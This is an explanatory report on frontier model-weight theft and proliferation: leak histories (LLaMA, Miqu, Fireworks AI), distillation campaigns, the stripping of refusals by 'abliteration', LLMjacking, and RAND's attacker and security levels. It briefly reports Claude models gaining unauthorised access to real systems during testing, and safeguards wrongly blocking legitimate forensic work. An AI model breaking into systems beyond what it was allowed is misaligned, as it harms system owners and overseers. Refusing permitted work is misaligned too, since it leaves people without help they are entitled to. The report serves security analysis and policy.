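# Model-weight theft and the spread of frontier AI capability

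## What exclusive access to a model means and how it can be lost

Frontier models are AI models that match or exceed the best in existence when they are built. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of them. These companies mostly keep their best models on computers they control and set the terms on which others can use them. Occasionally a company restricts access much further. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which, as Tech Brew (2026) reported, gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions exclusive access to a model named Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at attacking computer systems, and the chosen organisations were to use it for defence. A group on the chat platform Discord later told Bloomberg that it had gained access to the model on the day of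 the announcement.

Exclusive access means that only people the developer has chosen can use a capability. Proliferation is the spread of that capability to anyone else. Developers have a commercial reason to prevent proliferation, since a rival would otherwise get cheaply what they spent a great deal to build. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives a public reason in its study of how to guard models. It argues that the risks from future models may become a matter of national security, in which case the loss of a model would harm others besides its owner.

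### Weights, and why a copy costs so little

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out roughly random. During training, a program feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Anyone who has the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

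Producing a model's weights is the expensive part. RAND cites estimates of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4 (a GPU-year is one specialised AI chip working for a year), with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, so the figures are old, but they show the order of magnitude a developer faced even then. A developer also needs training data and the research that makes the training work.

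All of that ends up in a set of files. RAND puts the storage for a frontier model in the terabytes, which is consistent with a trillion weights at two bytes each taking up two terabytes. An ordinary one-gigabit line carries that much data in about four and a half hours. Running a model is also cheap compared with training it, and a thief pays only to run it. In 2024, RAND estimated that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes (about four for every three words). At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

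The size of the weight files helps the defender a little, because terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a document. It also helps that hardly any of the many people who use a frontier model need to read its weights. RAND concentrates on weights partly for these reasons. The architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorize it.

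### How a closed model reaches its users

A model has closed weights if the files stay with the developer and the cloud companies it has picked as hosts. Customers reach such a model through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection to the servers. The customer's program sends text with a secret key that identifies the account, and the server runs the model and returns only the answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, so anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own machines. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared such a model to a helper "you just get to take home" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

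Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can do with a model. Refusals come from training, so they are in the weights and any copy of the model includes them. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Monitoring means that the developer watches accounts and bans users who misuse the model. Filters and monitoring work only while the developer, or a host it trusts, runs the model.

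Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to a commentary on ai.rud.is (2026) about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Fable 5 has broader filters, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

A model's trained refusals do little to stop someone who has a copy of its weights. "Abliteration" alters a model so that it stops refusing requests, and Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 results for the word. The practice is clearly not rare, though the number of results doesn't measure how well each version works.

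Safeguards can also block legitimate users. After OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack. Its staff used open-weight models instead. The premise that exclusive access is worth defending also has serious opponents. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

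### Five routes out

Capability can reach people the developer did not choose in at least five ways. Someone can take a copy of the weights, or use the model on its usual servers without permission (stolen access). A competitor can train its own model on the original's answers (distillation). Someone can steal the research methods behind the model, or others can develop the same capability independently.

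| Route | What the recipient holds | Can the developer take it back? | Do the safeguards still apply? | What else the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model | No | Only the refusals in the weights, which the holder can strip out | Hardware to run the model; the architecture, or the skill to infer it from the files |
| Stolen access | A working connection, plus the answers already received | Yes, by cancelling the key or account, though not the answers | Yes, if the developer runs them on that connection | Very little beyond an internet connection |
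| Distillation | A different model with some of the original's abilities | No; the developer can only cut off further answers | Probably not; the copier decides on new ones | A model to train, chips, engineers, and a great many accounts |
| Stolen insights | Knowledge of how to build better models | No | None carry over | Computing power, data, talent and time |
| Independent catch-up | A model of similar ability | There is nothing to take back | Only what the new developer adds, and users can strip refusals from open weights | All that a frontier developer needs; for someone who downloads an open release, only hardware |

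Stolen access is the mildest row in the table, but several of its cells need a caveat. Researchers at the security firm Symantec use "LLMjacking" for one common form, in which an attacker steals access to someone else's model and leaves the owner to pay. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) notes that the attacker also stays anonymous and avoids the provider's bans. The developer can cut off stolen access, but only after discovering it. In an incident that Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but by then the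 models had been exposed for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, the exposure included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Stolen access is subject only to the safeguards the developer has switched on for that connection, which may be fewer than the public gets.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation becomes a route of proliferation when a competitor does it against the owner's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bans did not end the practice, because new accounts replaced the banned ones. In September 2026 three American agencies widened the accusation to six companies. NSA, CISA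 and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy and says that it shortens development and lowers training costs. Anthropic's account calls for some caution, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses its post to argue for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of a finished model's ability came from them.

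Algorithmic insights can also be stolen, though there may be no file to take. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Participants in the research group's expert workshop said that some of the most valuable insights are small enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A stolen insight doesn't give its holder a model to run immediately, but it helps them build better models for years if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. A small criminal group may be able to profit from one only by selling it to a richer buyer.

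Security measures don't affect catch-up, unlike the other ways of losing exclusive access. A developer can keep exclusive access to its *model* but lose exclusive access to a *capability* when another company's model can do the same things. How close others have come depends partly on the task. CBS News relayed Moonshot's claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

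Catch-up and distillation are hard to tell apart, and much of the political argument concerns the distinction. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds Chinese open-weight models near the frontier and attributes much of that apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. If they are right, Kimi K3 is partly the result of copying, even though it looks like evidence of independent catch-up. The distinction doesn't affect when a capability stopped being exclusive, but it matters a lot in judging whether the developer could have kept it exclusive for longer, because a developer can at least try to block copying.

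### Three claims that are easy to confuse

News reports about AI companies and hackers often run together three statements that mean different things.

"The weights were stolen" means that a copy of them is now somewhere the developer does not control. "The model was used without permission" means that someone got answers they had no right to from the model on its developer's or host's servers, without copying the weights. "Someone has shown they can break in" means that a person, a group or an AI system has entered some computer system without authorisation. This is evidence of intrusion capability, but does not by itself show whether anyone accessed a model.

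Someone can steal a model's weights, use the model without permission, or break into its developer's systems without doing either of the others. An invented company, Larch, keeps a closed model on its servers. If an engineer whose job includes handling the weights copies them to a few drives and leaves the drives in a drawer at home, she has stolen the weights, but she used her own login, so nobody has broken in, and nobody has queried the model without permission. If a former contractor instead discovers that his old key still works and spends a weekend chatting with the model, he has used it without permission, but he hasn't copied the weights, and using a key that Larch forgot to cancel is little evidence that he can hack. If a criminal gang instead gets into Larch's payroll system through an unknown software flaw, it has shown that it can break in, but it has neither the weights nor any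 answers from the model, because the payroll system isn't connected to the servers that run the model.

The same questions apply to real incidents, though these are rarely as clear-cut. When reports of the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic said that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems, as The Next Web reported. The claim concerned use without permission, and nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that weights were taken. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents of a different kind, in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents show that an AI system can break in, but to steal weights an intruder would also have to reach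 the right servers, gain read access to the files and move terabytes out unnoticed.

A warning about weak defences differs from all three. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carries a Reuters story from December 2026 about a Financial Times report that both companies sit at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Reuters could not verify the report. If true, it bears on how hard a theft would be, but it does not describe an actual theft.

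Exclusive access to a capability lasts only until someone else gets it by the fastest of the five routes, since all five are open at once. Better security for the weights can't extend that period beyond the catch-up lag, the time until others reach the same capability through their own work or from open releases. The consequences depend on who gets the capability and by which route. A few hobbyists using a key that Anthropic can cancel are a much smaller problem than model files on a public download site. For the firms in Project Glasswing, the length of exclusive access limited how much software they could repair before outsiders had a model as good as theirs.

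## Known leaks of model weights

The two best-documented leaks of language-model weights, from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024, each began with someone who had permission to hold a copy. Break-ins at companies that store other firms' models are harder to interpret. The public record contains almost no leaks of closed frontier models.

### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. In the accompanying paper, Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, on most tests. GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after the announcement, so LLaMA was strong but probably not a frontier model.

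Meta released LLaMA's weights case by case to researchers who applied through a form. Access was meant for academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research labs, and the licence ruled out commercial use. But approved applicants downloaded the files, and after that Meta had only the licence to stop them from passing on copies.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so no central server is needed. The four models together have about 117 billion weights, or roughly 235 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around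 its approval process, and it defended how it had released the model.

Takedown requests achieved little. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a page with a script that fetched the weights from another server, and GitHub removed the page the next day. But a torrent has no single host that can comply with such a notice, and everyone who had finished the download could keep sharing the whole model.

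By then outsiders had made the model much easier to run. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an Apple laptop. It relied on quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Using about 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the smallest model from around 13 gigabytes to around 4, with some loss of quality. Within days hobbyists had it running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that took about ten seconds to produce each token.

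LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. Researchers at Stanford University showed how cheaply others could add this ability. Their model Alpaca, announced on 13 March, was based on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They took 175 human-written examples of instructions with good responses and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on those examples for three hours on eight specialised chips, for less than $100. When five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

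That comparison was small, the judges had built one of the two models, and it doesn't show that the models were equally capable in general. The amount of computing Stanford used is more informative. Its step took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours, whereas Meta's paper reports 82,432 chip-hours for training the original 7-billion-parameter model. Stanford therefore needed about 1/3,400 of the computing that Meta had already done, and anyone who had the weights didn't have to repeat Meta's part.

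Alpaca was not a product of the leak, since Meta had invited academics to apply for access. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance, but it published the training data and code. The leak made those useful to people Meta had never approved, and within days an outside developer had reproduced the method on a single gaming graphics card. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but the method was already public.

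In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risks of the release. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and, in most circumstances, use commercially. The leak therefore gave unapproved users a head start of about four and a half months over Meta's open release. The leak may also have influenced Meta's decision to open its models, in which case the head start was longer.

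### Miqu, 2024

On 28 January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its API. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. He said Mistral had built that model by further training Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly.

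Mensch had an interest in calling the model old, and nobody outside the company could check how far its newer work had advanced. Still, his explanation fits what users had found, and no other has emerged. Mistral made little effort to get the files back. Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider attribution.

Mistral could in principle have used the watermark to identify which customer's copy had leaked, but the watermark did not prevent the leak. The leaker released only quantised files, which are awkward to train further. Another user soon converted them back to the standard format, though this could not restore the precision lost in quantisation.

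Outsiders have also published stolen weights. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small American company that sells story-writing and image-generating models, disclosed a breach of its code repositories. The stolen files, which NovelAI had not given to anyone, included the weights of its image models and circulated by torrent. As with LLaMA and Miqu, whoever took the weights wanted other people to have them.

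### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Many firms keep their models with a hosting company, so one break-in there can expose several owners' weights. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), a team from the security firm Wiz showed this risk by uploading malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, breaking out of the software partitions that separate customers, and reaching other customers' private models and data. The researchers reported the flaws, and the three providers fixed them.

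Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs mostly open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. It suffered two break-ins in October 2026 and discovered the first on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to read stored settings in a limited number of customer accounts, including passwords and access keys. Fireworks at first said it had found no evidence of access to models or training data, and Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still repeated that statement in early November.

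On 9 November, the company updated its notice to acknowledge an "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks attributed the attack to a well-known criminal group that was after money.

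The same notice disclosed a second breach. On 23 October attackers compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they used that access to reach the company's development machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed and stopped them the same day. Claims Journal reported the breach in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). UNN, a Ukrainian news agency summarising Bloomberg's report, said the attackers reached tens of thousands of files.

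Published accounts of the notice differ in how specifically they describe the compromised data. Greig lists billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data" for the second breach. Inc. Russia, citing Fireworks, includes model weights, as does Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*. So attackers probably reached some weights in the second breach, and in the first they reached models that were unfinished in some sense. It is unclear whether they copied out complete models, and whose models these were. "Impact" could cover anything from opening a folder to downloading everything in it, and an "incomplete" model might be an unfinished training run or a set of files with some missing.

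Ownership affects how serious this is. If the files were copies of public open-weight models, the thieves gained nothing they couldn't have downloaded legally. A customer's own version is a different matter, since the customer may have trained it further on private data. No developer of a closed frontier model is among the victims that have come forward, and the losses those victims describe are of other things:

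- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.
- Uber lost drivers' personal details, including licence numbers, and is notifying nearly 150,000 people, by Inc. Russia's count.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of recorded coding sessions. As Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* recounts, the attacker copied the recordings and found working passwords in some of them. The intrusion ended with a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

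Fireworks believes that the attackers wanted keys for LLMjacking. That would make sense for criminals, who can resell a working key the same day but would have to find a buyer for an obscure company's half-trained model.

The change in Fireworks's account is also a reason to read other companies' early denials carefully. "No evidence of access" means that investigators have found none so far. Fireworks first reported "no evidence" about models, then reported "impact" about five weeks later, after an outside investigation. Similarly, Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November but didn't tell it until 6 November that Notion's customers' data might be involved.

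### The record for closed frontier models

No closed frontier model is publicly known to have leaked as LLaMA did. Alper's autumn 2026 Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasts the many reports of Chinese companies distilling American models with the few known cases of stolen weights.

The story was prompted by letters from Ro Khanna, the congressman who represents Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their companies' weights illegally, and for a description of their defences. Khanna argued that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could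 endanger all of humanity. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. Apparently none of the five companies has since published a reply to Khanna, and nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights.

Companies have exposed access to their private models without exposing the weights. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes how an xAI employee published a key on GitHub that worked with at least 60 private models, some of them unreleased and some apparently trained on data from Elon Musk's other companies. GitGuardian, a firm that scans for exposed keys, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April.

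ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% of the companies had leaked some. One unnamed company had leaked Hugging Face tokens that gave access to about a thousand private models. Hugging Face stores model files, so a token with the right permissions would have let a stranger download them. Wiz tried to warn every company it had found leaking, but about half of its warnings got no response or never arrived.

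Well-meaning outsiders found the exposure in both cases, but it is unclear from either account whether someone with worse intentions had found it earlier. The accounts are also not evidence that anyone could have reached a frontier model's weights this way, because a developer can keep those on separate systems with much tighter controls.

### How much the silence proves

The known cases are a biased sample because public leaks are easier to discover than secret thefts. When someone posts weights on 4chan or Hugging Face, the developer can find out without a security team. A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep quiet, since it might want to steal the next model too, and a developer that learned of the theft could fix the vulnerability. The developer may also not notice the theft, because copying the weights leaves the original files in place.

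The strength of the evidence from silence depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Call that chance *d*, and let *p* be the probability someone gave to a theft before considering that no reports have appeared. By Bayes' rule, the probability after hearing nothing should be

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose someone starts with a 30% estimate that a theft has occurred. (This figure and the disclosure rates below are invented.) If nine in ten such thefts would become public, the absence of reports should lower the estimate to about 4%. If only one in ten would, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. The first case resembles a leak by a customer or a hobbyist. A theft by a capable intelligence service is probably much closer to the second.

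Disclosure rules raise *d* less than one might expect. American state laws on data breaches mainly cover personal information. Uber filed notices with several state attorneys general because the thieves had taken people's driving licence details, but a developer that lost only its own weights might have no customer to notify under those laws. Governments also keep some of what they know secret. The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report on Chinese AI models has a classified annex, and the public can't tell whether it mentions stolen weights.

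There are also reasons to think that *d* isn't close to zero. If a thief lets many people use a stolen model, some of them may recognize it, as Miqu's users did when they matched its answers to Mistral's within days. Someone involved may also talk. The distillation campaigns are a little indirect evidence too. If Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are right, those companies probably didn't have Claude's weights at the time, because with the weights they could have produced the same answers on their own chips without risking their accounts. This is little evidence that an intelligence service didn't have the weights, since it might well not share a stolen model with its own country's companies.

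Khanna's request could reduce the uncertainty because it covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. A developer that has caught several serious attempts can detect some of them, so its belief that none succeeded is somewhat credible. If a developer with a valuable model reports no attempts, there may have been none, or it may have been unable to detect them.

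## How frontier weights could be stolen and how well they are guarded

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) wrote the most detailed public study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, for RAND. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each, and described five levels of defence. Journalists and security specialists now use those levels to rate AI companies.

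### How RAND reached its estimates

Too few thefts of frontier weights are known to calculate the odds of one, so RAND relied on published accounts of other break-ins and on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. Six were government information security specialists, and another six were prominent in the security industry.

RAND listed a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real computer system. A method also qualified if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts said they knew of real cases that had never become public. Outsiders cannot check the entries that rest on secret cases.

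The experts then estimated each method's chance of success. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops to debate the results in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The final scores are therefore RAND's judgement of where opinion centred, and nobody could recalculate them from the answers.

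### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, with defences that would probably stop it. The counts in this table come from Nevo and colleagues' scores for the 38 methods.

| Attacker | Resources, at most roughly | Methods with a 60% or better chance | Methods with a 20% or lower chance | Matching defence |
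|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | 0 | 28 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 | 23 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | 13 | 9 | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure | 18 | 1 | SL4 |
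| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | 29 | 0 | SL5 |

The categories describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in several rows. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but save OC5 operations for a few targets. So whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 depends on how much a state wants its model.

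OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers, who have almost no budget but can already reach sensitive systems, and criminal gangs, which have money and tools but no inside access at the start. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight methods in nine categories

| Category | Examples | Methods | 60% or better for OC3 | 60% or better for OC5 |
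|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software flaws | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff, using exposed passwords | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining access controls | Flaws or backdoors in encryption and login systems | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main defences | Badly configured systems, less secure copies | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
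| Hard-to-reach data and networks | Wiretaps, reaching isolated computers | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Physical access | Planted devices, armed break-ins | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Compromised suppliers, equipment or code | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, extortion, planted employees | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Many of the past incidents that RAND cites are mundane. The breach of LastPass, a password-storage company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware had reportedly made $5.9 million by 2018 by exploiting flaws that had been public since 2010 to 2012. In Operation Aurora, attackers used targeted phishing (messages written to trick particular people) to get at trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies.

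Companies with good security staff can still be breached. Attackers infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. RAND also lists American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In the Iranian case, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at a plant that had no internet connection. This is the standard example of an attack crossing an "air gap", the physical separation of a computer from outside networks.

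Some methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The attackers who broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026 also used fairly ordinary methods, relying on internal credentials in one breach and a compromised cloud supplier in the other. Miqu leaked from a copy that Mistral had let a customer hold, so nobody had to breach Mistral's own defences.

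A developer has to cover all nine categories, because strength in one doesn't make up for a gap in another. If it fixes every flaw in its software but forgets a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief can steal that copy.

### What the scores show and what they can't

More capable attackers have an advantage partly because they succeed more often with ordinary methods. In RAND's example, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while a top-priority state operation has more than an 80% chance. Attackers at OC1 and OC2 have a 20% or lower chance of succeeding with bribery or extortion, but crime syndicates and insiders at OC3 have a 60% or better chance with either.

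Other methods are realistic only for states. Nine score 20% or less for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for at least some states. (RAND counts eight in its text and about a dozen in its summary, which suggests how rough the exercise is.) One of the nine is getting an agent hired at the company, which RAND gives a 40–60% chance in a standard state operation and more than 80% in a top-priority one. An armed break-in gets 20–40% in the former and 60–80% in the latter. Even a military takeover of the building gets 20–40% at OC5.

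RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 defences, plus whatever specific defence the method is supposed to overcome, so none of these figures is the chance that someone steals Claude or GPT. A company at SL3 should be a harder target. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. If a theft takes four steps and the attacker has an independent 70% chance at each, the chance of completing all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

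Theft becomes more likely with more attempts. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of completing a theft, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. RAND's scores don't include this effect because they describe a single operation against a single target. Estimating the overall chance of theft would also require knowing how many groups are trying and how far their chances depend on the same weaknesses, and RAND had no data on either.

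RAND's researchers suspected their scores were too low, because most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national-security experts said nearly all the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores could also be biased upward, since people who spend their careers on an attack may overrate it, but RAND had no way to measure that. The scores date from 2024, before AI agents broke into real companies, and RAND marked all five AI-specific methods as likely to change very quickly.

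RAND's experts agreed fairly well about attackers up to OC3 and much less about states. Some thought SL3 defences would be enough against everyone, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most of the political argument about weight theft concerns China, so it depends on the part of the table where the experts disagreed most.

### The main defences

RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers make it necessary. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern commercial products and cloud providers. SL2 applies good practice everywhere, keeps weights on servers instead of staff laptops, and adds outside testing. SL3 adds protection against insiders. At SL4 the developer stores weights in isolation and does not rely on software alone to protect them. SL5 requires keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection,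 except for the copies that serve customers. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because well-resourced attackers can probably get through some of them. In 2026 RAND extended the scheme to algorithmic insights.

The first step in protecting weights is to keep fewer copies, because a developer can't monitor copies it has lost track of. Copies tend to accumulate as teams train, test, adapt and serve a model. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of systems that control and record who uses them.

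When fewer people have access to the weights, a spy has fewer employees to bribe, blackmail or impersonate. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Hardened interfaces ease that disagreement. Few researchers need to read the weight files themselves, so a developer can let them send instructions through a small, simple program that returns only results. An attacker who takes over a researcher's account then has the same limited access, though he might still find a flaw in the program.

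Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and someone who controls the machine could copy them at that point. A processor with confidential computing keeps the weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read, and it proves which software is running before it receives the decryption key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step for weight security, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Confidential computing wouldn't help if the approved software leaked the weights.

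In a May 2024 summary, RAND said that most of its priority measures were achievable within about a year and that frontier companies had not yet fully put them in place.

### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights. Mistral says its Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up 1.05 terabytes at one byte each. Transferring them would take about 2.3 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but 105 days under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day.

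A cap of 10 gigabytes a day allows 2.5 billion tokens of text, at about four bytes per token. That is generous for a research team, but a popular service may need more, and it will probably run on many groups of servers, each with its own cap. An intruder who could send data out through ten of those groups at once would need only ten and a half days to steal the weights. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

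A thief can also shrink the files by quantising them to four bits per weight, as hobbyists did with LLaMA, which would cut the transfer from 105 days to about 52. Even the longer delay helps only if somebody notices the traffic in the meantime. Given how long RAND says advanced intruders usually stay hidden, a patient state might be willing to wait. If the limit is set only in software, an intruder who controls the right machine can remove it, which is why RAND's SL4 includes hardware enforcement.

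The cap doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, and it doesn't protect another copy at a cloud host that has no cap. It also doesn't stop people from using the model where it is. A competitor can distill the model from answers that stay well within the limit, and an algorithmic insight may fit in a single message.

### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which would leave both exposed to a major state's hackers. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters, whose story Daily Sabah carried, could not verify the claim. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI,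 Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

Neither company disputes the rating in the responses to the newspaper that Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* summarises. OpenAI called model security a core priority and said it uses many layers of protection, some of which rely on AI. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more to withstand advanced state attacks, and described protecting the strongest models as a national-security matter that calls for cooperation with government.

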